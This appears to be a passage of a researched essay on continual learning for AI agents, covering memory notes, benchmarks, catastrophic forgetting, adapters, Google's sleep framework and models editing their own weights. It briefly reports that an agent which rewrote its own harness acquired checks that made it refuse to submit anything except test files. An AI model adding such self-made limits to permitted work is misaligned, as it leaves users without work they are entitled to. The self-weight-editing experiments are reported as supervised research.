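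It would also miss anything that nobody wrote down. Dividing the code differently won't help with that, and neither will a larger window.

How well a project divides also depends on its design. If a search program has a separate interface for adding languages, an agent can add Go without reading the code for Java. If one long function mixes the rules for every language, the agent has to read the Java code too. An agent that lets its code erode therefore makes the rest of its job harder to divide.

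## Learning from job to job without changing the model

Compaction and sub-agents can let an agent finish a job much larger than its context window, but the next job starts from the same weights. Whether the agent does better on that job depends on what it kept from the earlier one. Patel thinks models' limited ability to learn from job to job is the main reason companies can't yet use them the way they use employees. Others think agents can keep enough of what they learn in ordinary text files.

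### Patel's challenge and the reply

In June 2025, Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than the average new hire, but it doesn't improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He thought nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

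Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are poor, but they improve after he rewrites a few paragraphs. The improvement disappears when the session ends.

He returned to the subject in December 2025 with the example of a biologist who has to recognize a certain kind of cell on microscope slides. A developer could train a model to do that, but every lab prepares its slides differently, and the job includes many other small tasks like it. An employee learns them all without anyone building a training program for each.

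The AI policy writer Dean Ball, the economist Samuel Hammond, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka and Mowshowitz disagree with Patel. They expect notes, skill files and in-context learning to be enough. This approach is attractive because a model can read months of notes in minutes before every job, and a lesson that one copy writes down is available to every other copy the same day, unlike anything an employee learns. Both sides agree that models learn inside a context window, but they disagree about how much of that learning is lost when it is written down.

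### How a lesson reaches the next job

Suppose the agent has just broken a deployment by changing a database in the wrong order. A typical memory system works like this:

1. When the job ends, the harness asks the model to review the record and write down what it learned. The model writes: "Add the new column before deploying code that uses it. The reverse order caused an outage."
2. The harness saves the note. It can go into an instruction file that the model reads at the start of every session, or into a searchable store with thousands of others. A longer procedure can become a skill file, which has a one-line description at the top. The model normally sees only the descriptions and opens a file when its description fits the job.
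3. When a new job arrives, the harness looks for relevant notes. A common method is to convert each note and the new task into lists of numbers, a and b, and pick the notes with the highest similarity, a·b / (|a||b|).
4. The harness puts the chosen notes into the context window next to the task. From there on, they work through ordinary in-context learning.

Every step can go wrong. The model may identify the wrong cause. The search may miss the note because the new task mentions "renaming a field" and the note mentions a column. A note that was correct in March may be wrong by June because the company has changed its deployment tool.

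Keeping the full record of every job would avoid the first two problems, but the context window doesn't have room. In *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the full record of a bug fix averaged about 25,600 tokens and its closing summary 217. A million-token window would hold 39 full records or about 4,600 summaries. An agent that did five such jobs a day would fill the window with full records in eight working days.

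### Separating learning from prior ability

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score proves even less, since a strong model can do well without using its experience at all. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system through the same sequence of tasks twice. In one run it keeps whatever it likes from earlier tasks. In the other, the researchers wipe everything after each task. The gain on a task is the difference between the two scores, and over a whole sequence they express it as a share of the possible improvement:

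gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

One of the benchmark's sequences has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those queries it doesn't need. If an agent that starts fresh needs 12 queries and one with experience needs 3, their scores are 0.2 and 0.8, and the gain is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Halfway through the sequence, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

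The other five sequences consist of 19 GitHub issues in one codebase, 90 scans of a radio band, 20 patient studies, 120 rounds of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and 12 sales forecasts, bringing the total to 301 tasks. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each design. The researchers couldn't string together tasks from existing benchmarks because those tasks are designed to be independent, so solving one contest mathematics problem, for example, hardly helps with the next.

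### Full histories against memory systems

The benchmark's current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, allows a comparison of several kinds of memory on the same model:

| Model | What carries over | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code's own session, with compaction | 24.1% | $39 |
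| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A notepad that the model keeps updating | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a searchable store of short memories | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context window | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | A notepad that the model keeps updating | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex's own session, with compaction | 12.0% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook revised after each task | 7.7% | $63 |

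None of the dedicated memory systems seems to have reliably improved on keeping the full history in context. Asawa and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that plain in-context learning beats these systems. The total scores support that, and ACE and the notepads did clearly worse on most measures, but the result for Mem0 is less clear. In their paper, whose figures differ slightly from the leaderboard's, Mem0 and the full history had almost identical gains with GPT-5.4 (20.2% and 20.1%), with error margins of 6 and 9 points.

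The sequences were also short enough that keeping everything was practical. An agent that works somewhere for six months has to choose what to keep, so the result is a warning about how much is lost in choosing, rather than a reason to do without notes.

For coding agents, the most discouraging result is that the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, needed about as many steps per GitHub issue with experience as without. Its gains came mostly from sales forecasts, radio scans and the database. Perhaps an agent can search a repository so quickly that knowing its layout saves little, but that would also mean it learned nothing else of value from 19 jobs in the same code.

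In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the project, described some of the agents' failures. One agent forecast sales too high, corrected itself, and learned that its new number was too low. It then went back to the first number instead of trying something in between. Another wrongly decided that a new patient study used a different set of definitions, and it ignored the data. Asawa suspects that memory files can make this worse because a model tends to trust what it has already written down. He expects better memory systems to bring more progress but thinks lasting improvement will require weight updates.

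### Finding the right note

Zhu and colleagues tested how much depends on retrieval. They had Claude Code attempt 1,100 real bug fixes and saved the records. Then they gave agents 376 further issues, each linked on GitHub to one of the earlier ones. On a subset of 99, they compared several ways of supplying Claude Sonnet 4.5 with short notes from the earlier jobs:

| How the agent gets its notes | How often they include the right earlier job | Issues solved |
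|---|---|---|
| No notes | | 26% |
| The agent picks summaries itself | 36% | 22% |
| Mem0 | 39% | 24% |
| OpenViking | 52% | 29% |
| Supermemory | 60% | 30% |
| The researchers supply the right summary | 100% | 34% |

Each percentage point here is a single issue, so small differences mean nothing, and the notes also varied in length and style. But the pattern is plausible, and notes seem to have helped once the search found the right job about half the time. Below that rate, they may have done more harm than good. Length also mattered, since the agent solved only 27% of issues when the researchers supplied the full record of the right job instead of its summary.

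Even with perfect retrieval, where each agent was given the right summary, the five agents solved only 1 to 5 percentage points more of the full set of 376 issues than without it. In at least 113 cases, the same pull request had fixed both the earlier issue and the new one, so those summaries should have been unusually relevant. But Zhu and colleagues didn't remove summaries of poor attempts, and better summaries might have helped more.

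### Lessons applied to the wrong work

A correct lesson can also do damage if the agent applies it too widely. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this with an agent that repairs small programs from several families, such as boundary errors and ordering errors. After practising on one family, the agent writes itself a short skill, and a set of tests checks that the skill helps. The researchers then changed only which tasks received it:

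| Which tasks receive the skill | Average score |
|---|---|
| All families | 0.713 |
| None | 0.775 |
| Only the family it came from | 0.816 |

The skill had passed its tests, but the agent did worse when the skill was shared with every task than when it learned nothing. Using the skill only on its own family of tasks made the agent do better than learning nothing. However, every task in this experiment had a label naming its family, which a real bug report lacks.

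Rules in the harness can do far more damage than notes can. Some agents improve by rewriting the prompts, tools and checks in their own harness. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let an agent do this on one kind of software task and then on another. Practising bug fixes raised its score on a sample of SWE-bench problems from 82% to 94%. Further practice on adding features then lowered that score to 32%. When the second task was writing tests instead, its bug-fixing score fell almost to zero.

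In 87% of the cases where the agent began to fail a task it used to pass, the cause was a check the harness had acquired for the new work. For example, an agent that has learned to write tests may refuse to submit anything except a test file, so it can't submit a bug fix. The model's weights hadn't changed, so restoring the old harness for bug fixes should bring the ability back. This kind of forgetting is therefore much easier to repair than forgetting in the weights. Zhao and colleagues used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and samples of 30 to 50 tasks, but effects this large are unlikely to be chance.

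### Rules that no model could know beforehand

Most of these tests use work that resembles a model's training data, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned on the job. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 20 new text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar and sometimes contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can keep notes between attempts. The agent's improvement is the average of its last two or three scores minus the average of its first two or three.

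| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

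The agents ran in a harness called OpenCode unless the table names Claude Code. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the last row shows the top student's score in each, so a typical student presumably did much worse. The best agents therefore learn small sets of new rules about as well as talented people, without any change to their weights. This is probably the best evidence so far for the view that notes are enough.

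People still had an advantage when a game required a new strategy. After a disappointing attempt, the three best students in each game reached a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often repeated whatever had worked before, and memory sometimes contributed to this repetition. In a game about forging gems, one system tried a combination of ingredients that failed, then wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

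Unedited records avoid that problem because they keep the original evidence, which is still available when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. With the model Kimi K3, they led to a larger improvement (+16.9) than any of the four methods that distil lessons or workflows. With Claude Opus 5, two of those methods did about as well as unedited records or slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest attaching each rule to the events behind it, so that an agent can check them again. This seems sensible, and a coding agent would need little more than a link to an old log.

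### A head start or a better result

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. As in Continual Learning Bench, one version of each agent kept its session and files, and the other started each problem fresh. The researchers measured the final score and the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that jumps from 0 to 80 points after 5 minutes and then stops improving averages 67, while one that makes the same jump after 15 minutes averages 40.

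| Agent | Final score when starting fresh | Effect of experience on the average over time | Effect on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. Agents with experience led by 24 points on average a quarter of the way through, but by only about 1 point at the deadline. They led because their first working solution came sooner and was sometimes better. After that, they improved no faster than agents without experience.

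The researchers also tried passing on only short "insight cards" that agents had written about earlier experiments. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. Some of the benefit of notes may come from general reminders about good practice, which an agent could get without doing the earlier jobs. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. Qin and colleagues also cite AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues with controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks, as evidence that keeping experience doesn't always help.

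*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) looks closest to a real job. It has 120 series of five assignments, written by more than 50 professionals in fields from chip design to law, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42% of the 600 assignments. With feedback and a second attempt after each failure, it passed 48% and completed 28 of the 120 series.

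These numbers show that the work is hard, but they don't measure learning from job to job. The second attempt tests whether an agent can use feedback on its current assignment. To measure what the agent gained from earlier series, the researchers would have to run it again with its memory wiped before each series, as the paper acknowledges. The low completion rate isn't evidence of forgetting either. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 series and the second in 68 of those, or 66%. Among the series that reached each of the next three assignments, its success rates were 69%, 85% and 70%. It failed at a fairly steady rate, though the easier series probably lasted longest.

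### Whether stronger models gain more

The results appear to conflict. Stronger models mostly improved more in the hidden-rule games, but the two strongest gained nothing in final quality on the machine-learning problems. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from a full history than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% compared with 24.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash.

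The most likely explanation is how much the model already knew. GPT-5.6 Sol has little to learn from its fourth forecasting problem, because pretraining and RL have already taught it what a good forecaster does. But its training couldn't have taught it a game's hidden rule, such as that stealing lunches leads to promotion. Much of what a new engineer learns about a company is also impossible to guess, so the games may be the better guide to that kind of learning. However, Continual Learning Bench also has hidden structure, and the pattern doesn't hold there. It has no results for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, so nobody knows whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would gain more.

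Stronger models seem better at applying a rule in a new situation. Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts in some games between attempts but kept the rules. Opus 5 then improved 14% more slowly than when the same game repeated exactly, and Sonnet 5 improved 54% more slowly. Weaker agents sometimes remembered that the third item on a menu had worked and chose the third item again, although the menu had changed.

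### What fits in a note

Notes work best for knowledge that someone can state in a few sentences and that clearly applies to a recognizable kind of job. Examples include the format of a price column, the order of steps in a deployment, and a customer's rule about how long to keep data. A company has thousands of such facts, and a new engineer spends much of the first six months collecting them. For these facts, the people who disagree with Patel have a good case, provided the agent can find the right note. The tests suggest that it often can't yet, but search is an ordinary engineering problem, and the better tools are already well ahead of the worse ones.

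However, a model can know a rule and still apply it badly. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly listed which guests had to avoid which rooms, then filled the safe rooms in order of arrival and had none left for a later guest. It planned better on the next attempt, but no note about the rules would have prevented the mistake. GEPA's rewritten prompts had a similar weakness on contest mathematics, where they helped less than RL.

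Text also seems to be a poor way to store judgement that builds up from many weak signals. A good sales forecaster adjusts the next estimate slightly after each error, without keeping a list of past errors. The agent that jumped back and forth between two forecasts had all the feedback it needed to do the same. Recognizing cells on a particular lab's slides and sensing that a design will cause trouble next year probably also depend on this kind of judgement. An agent could keep examples in its context, but it would need many, and the full records of more than a few dozen jobs are too long to keep there.

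Patel's saxophone comparison therefore fits part of an engineer's job but is misleading about the rest, and none of these tests measures how large each part is. Even in *Continual Learning Exam*, where agents work through all 120 series in a row, the slowest agent took only about 100 hours. No agent in any of the tests had to keep working for months with the results of its own design.

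## Learning from job to job by changing the model's weights

A model's weights already hold much of the judgement that is hard to put into notes. A model can often identify a function that looks wrong without a written rule, because training adjusted its weights many times towards code that works. Continuing to train an agent after release is an obvious way to give it an experienced engineer's feel for one company.

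The computing is surprisingly cheap. To run Llama 3 70B once through five million lines of code, or 50 million tokens, and adjust its weights takes about

6 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 7 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, or $15 at $2 an hour, although the model would have to be split across several chips. Reading the same code into a single context would cost about $2,300, because training can process the text in short pieces and full attention can't. The harder problems are getting the model to learn something useful from the text and keeping it from losing what it learned earlier.

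### How one lesson damages another

Suppose a tiny model decides how to start a database change. An output of 1 means adding the new column first, and 0 means deploying the new code first. The model has two weights and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 for every database change and x₂ is 1 only on the company's new platform. On the old platform the column goes first, and the model has learned this with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. On the new platform the code goes first, but the model still outputs 1.

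A developer now trains the model only on the new platform. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so training lowers both by the same amount and stops at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The output for the new platform is now correctly 0. But the output for the old platform has fallen from 1 to 0.5, halfway between the two answers, even though no training example contradicted the old rule.

This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The model could have followed both rules, since weights of 1 and −1 get both right, but nothing in the new examples pushes training towards those weights. Transformer reports that researchers first saw the problem in small networks more than 35 years ago, and cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more.

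The simplest protection is to penalize any change to the weights:

loss = error on the new task + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢ is the importance of each weight. If both weights count as equally important (F = 1), training ends up here:

| λ | Output for the old platform (should be 1) | Output for the new platform (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
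| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a stronger penalty, the model keeps more of the old rule but learns less of the new one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, can avoid the trade-off in this example by estimating how much the old task depends on each weight. The old platform's answer depends only on w₁, so the estimates are F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. The loss is then lowest at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, where both answers are right. In a large model, though, most weights probably matter a little to many tasks, so few are free to change.

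### Mixing in old data

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides methods for limiting forgetting into three groups: penalties like this one, extra capacity for new skills, and replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the tiny model, training on both platforms at once gives weights of 1 and −1 without any estimate of importance.

Whenever developers update a model, they can use replay, which means continuing from the existing weights and adding only a share of older data. If half the mixture is old, training on the 50 million tokens of company code takes 100 million tokens in total, and the computing cost rises from $15 to $30. Transformer describes updating as retraining on everything the model learned before plus the new material, but a reader rightly objected that this exaggerates the cost.

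But the company usually doesn't have the old data. It can have the model generate a substitute before training starts, but replay protects only the abilities that the mixture exercises. A mixture of code and English prose might preserve the model's skill at both while it gets worse at Portuguese or at refusing dangerous requests.

Careful training of a small part of the network may be enough to teach a model individual facts. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that its method can make 100,000 edits and works on models with 72 billion parameters, without loss of general abilities. Most research on continual learning has been at a much smaller scale. But an agent can also save such facts in notes, so the method works best for the kind of learning where agents least need to change their weights.

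### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they have about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Adapters of this rank for every large matrix in Llama 3 70B would take up about 0.4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model.

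Adapters are already in commercial use. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers train them for Gemini models. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. A note is enough to change a recipe, but turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

If an adapter causes forgetting, the company can remove it and get the original model back. But the model can still forget while the adapter is on. The tiny model, for example, would make the same mistake on the old platform if an adapter supplied the −0.5 on each weight. The company could switch adapters on only for suitable jobs, but then something has to recognize which jobs those are, much as a memory system has to find the right note.

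### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

A model often handles a job well once it has read an example, so the model with the example in view can teach the model without it. Self-distillation fine-tuning does this by having the model rate its attempt after reading a correct example from someone else, such as an engineer's plan for a database change on the new platform. Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO works in much the same way, but the model reads error messages or its own successful attempts instead. Self-distillation fine-tuning should cause less forgetting than training the model to copy the engineer's plan word for word, because the targets stay near what the model already writes, so training has less to change.

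*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Google researchers (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence for this. It reports that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 49.8% on the 2024 AIME contest before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the score to 47.3%, while self-distillation raised it to 51.6%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, however, self-distillation lowered the score on the 2025 contest from 68.1% to 67.4%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so each of these changes amounts to less than one problem.

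Test-time training updates a model's weights for a single task. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, the software can make practice puzzles by rotating the examples or hiding one of them, train a temporary adapter on these, and then answer the real question. It usually discards the adapter afterwards. The method therefore helps a model adapt to the current task, but it is continual learning only if the model retains something useful for later tasks.

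*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, which also trains the model to write its own study material. The model reads a passage and rewrites it, for instance as a list of implications. Training on this text changes the weights of a copy of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the copy does better than it did before training, RL makes the model more likely to write that kind of material.

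The rewriting makes a large difference. In a comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, a model answered 31.9% of questions about a passage it hadn't read. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.4%, while SEAL reached 46.7%. A company that trained a model on its repository without rewriting it might therefore gain little for its $15. SEAL costs far more because it has to train and test a new copy of the model for each piece of study material it evaluates, and repeated rounds can still cause catastrophic forgetting.

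### Memory that changes while the model reads

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network M whose weights change during use. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, as in attention. The memory should output v when it receives k. If it doesn't, the error is large, which means the text was surprising, and the memory's weights change to reduce it:

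M ← (1 − α)M − η∇|M(k) − v|²

This leaves out momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. η sets how strongly the memory learns and α how quickly it forgets. If α were always 0.001, only about 37% of a stored association would remain after 1,000 updates, unless later updates refreshed it. Titans is trained in advance to set these rates based on the text, so it can keep some things longer than others.

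The largest Titans model in the published experiments had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, according to the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through a long text, a fine-tuned version stayed above 90% at a million tokens.

Nested Learning extends this idea to most of the model. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In the paper's test architecture, Hope, blocks of weights update at different speeds. A fast block might change every 1,000 tokens and a slower one every 10,000. The hope is that the fast block will learn the current project while the slow block retains what was true across the last ten projects.

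Hope slightly outperformed other designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*. The researchers also put the multi-speed blocks into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language largely wiped out the gains on the first. With three levels of memory, the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

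The evidence conflicts on how quickly the slowest block should change. According to the forum essay, more frequent updates improved results on long texts. Behrouz and colleagues report the opposite in later experiments and suggest that a more adaptable slow memory retains less. The right speed probably depends on how quickly the facts change, which a company's agent wouldn't know in advance.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning isn't a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to supply neatly packaged data and write the rules for which parts to update. Liu thinks a real continual learner would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and add the lesson without overwriting old ones. He warns that when several learning systems run together,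 it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

The translation result shows more than a trivial reduction in forgetting. But Liu's broader criticism holds, because the experimenters chose the languages, the order and the test, whereas an agent at work would first have to notice that its last deployment contained something worth learning. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubts that his method is enough by itself.

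### Google's sleep framework

On 27 October 2026, Google presented a schedule for moving what a model learns from fast blocks into slow ones. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes a phase in which a deployed model integrates new facts and improves its reasoning. The underlying paper, by Behrouz and colleagues, divides this phase into a consolidation stage and a rehearsal stage called "dreaming".

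During consolidation, the model stops taking in new data:

1. The software computes the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower block. These have the low-rank form of a LoRA adapter.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student has the updated fast block and the new weights.
4. Training adjusts only the new weights until the student's output resembles the teacher's. The student also gets a reward for completing the teacher's texts in a similar way.
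5. The software applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast block, so that the block can use them again.

The older weights in the slow block don't change, so the new lesson can't overwrite them directly. But the slowest block has no slower block to move its lessons into, so it presumably keeps adding new weights until the spare ones run out.

In the rehearsal stage, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. The software sends some of the computation through randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. It keeps the texts that seem most likely to change the model usefully. As in SEAL, the software then trains a copy of the model on each of these texts and rewards the model for those that improved the copy.

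Behrouz and colleagues tested this on questions about passages that the model could no longer see:

| Training | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without rehearsal | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Complete sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Rehearsal, the stage that builds on SEAL, produced most of the improvement. Consolidation, the new part, added only about 4 points by itself. The comparison also leaves out a model that has the passage in its context, which is the alternative a company would consider.

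On a set of visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved none from examples in its context, 10% with test-time training, 72.5% with SEAL and 80% with sleep. The researchers used only eight test puzzles, chosen after removing tasks that models of this kind couldn't solve. If each puzzle got five attempts, which would fit these percentages, the model succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts with sleep and 29 with SEAL.

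The language experiment is more encouraging for continual learning, because the model had to keep one skill while it acquired another. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the two languages, while the version with the most consolidation stages nearly matched its results from learning each language separately. But learning two languages in sequence is a much smaller test than learning through six months of work, and the models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

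Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that Google describes the framework as having a fixed architecture and training rules that people define. Some other coverage presented it as a model that makes itself smarter.

### Editing weights directly

All of these methods calculate weight changes from many small gradients. In November 2026, two groups tried having a model choose the changes by reasoning instead. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python session that blocked gradients. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit or inspect its internal activity.

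In one session, most of the model's answers ran into the limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction u that separated them. It then weakened this direction by 5% in two matrices of an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

With a longer limit of 16,384 tokens, this edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then added a check on reserved practice problems before each submission and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them and submitted one in three:

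| Session | Change in accuracy on the 490 problems | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 points | No |
| 2 | +4.0 points | Yes |
| 8 | +6.6 points | Yes |

The best edit, which added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every linear-attention layer, brought accuracy to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without reaching an answer.

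The edit seems mainly to have kept the model from looping. That is useful but quite different from learning a company's deployment rules, because the model could already solve many of these problems if it stopped in time. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose with each session. But every session began with the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, and three independent edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

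Model size mattered a great deal. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions added random noise that reduced their accuracy to zero. The researchers also overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion version, and the model repaired the copy well enough to raise its accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. This is good evidence that the model can find a fault in its weights, but adding new knowledge is a harder problem.

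The other group, at MIT, had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a math test, from 7.9% to 48.1%. This edit also stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra couldn't improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. This supports the view that these edits mostly remove one obvious fault.

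As of 26 November, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the self-editing result. The gains are on mathematics problems, with one family of models. Neither group has shown an agent that edits what it learned from one job into its weights and then does better on the next.

### Whether a new kind of learner is needed

All of these methods start from a model that learned mainly by predicting human text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, thinks this is the wrong place to start. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, whereas a real learner predicts what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong. He said a learner also needs a goal, because otherwise no outcome is better than another. Sutton thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so the system has to learn the details of its situation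 as it goes.

This fits the engineer's sixth month well, because a repository contains the plan for a deployment, but the engineer learns from watching the plan fail. Developers already use RL on tasks where a failing test is a real consequence, though, so today's agents don't learn from imitation alone. Sutton's criticism applies most strongly after release, when the consequences of an agent's actions no longer change its weights.

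Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that imitation can't produce a continual learner. A chess program might improve from beginner to champion by playing millions of games and changing its weights after each batch. A language model could learn to imitate the program's moves at every stage, but it wouldn't have the process that changes the program. If the program then started to learn a new game, the language model, with its weights frozen, could keep up only by reproducing the effects of millions of weight updates inside its context window.

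The argument is persuasive for skills that take a very long time to build, but weaker for smaller lessons, because frozen models can learn within their context. In the hidden-rule games, the best agents improved about as much as the top students. The argument also doesn't rule out a hybrid, in which imitation provides the starting knowledge and another process then updates the weights. SEAL and the sleep framework are early attempts at such a process. The forum essay suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines ideas a model already has, while weight updates might form new ones. That is plausible, but the experiments so far mainly test facts, languages and short puzzles, which may not require new ideas.

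If a new kind of learner turns out to be necessary, it might still arrive quickly. Scott Alexander's title *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is a fair warning to anyone reassured by the need for one. Developers could use the data centers, practice environments and harnesses they have already built. Google went from Titans to Nested Learning and the sleep framework in under two years. But designs that beat the transformer at a billion parameters have often lost their advantage in larger models, so fast publication is weak evidence that a working method is close.

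### Obstacles to deployment

The forum essay describes a hypothetical service in which companies pay for a model that the provider keeps training on their code, internal documents and public Slack messages. Since a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, even an expensive service might be worthwhile. The provider would still have to solve several problems that a better learning algorithm wouldn't remove.

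Giving each user separate weights requires more memory reads and more storage. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve 50 users who share the same weights, but if each user has a different set, the chip has to read all 50. Storing 1,000 customized copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would also take 140 TB. Adapters reduce this to about 0.4 TB and let users share the base model, so they look like the most practical option. Hope would let users share very little, because almost all of its weights can change in every session.

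Privacy is harder to protect in weights than in files. A search tool can check who is asking before it opens a salary spreadsheet, but a model trained on the spreadsheet may repeat its figures to anyone. If a customer asks a company to delete a record, the company can delete it from a file in seconds, but to remove its influence from the weights, the company may have to retrain an earlier version of the model without that record. Separate adapters for each company prevent leaks between companies but not within one.

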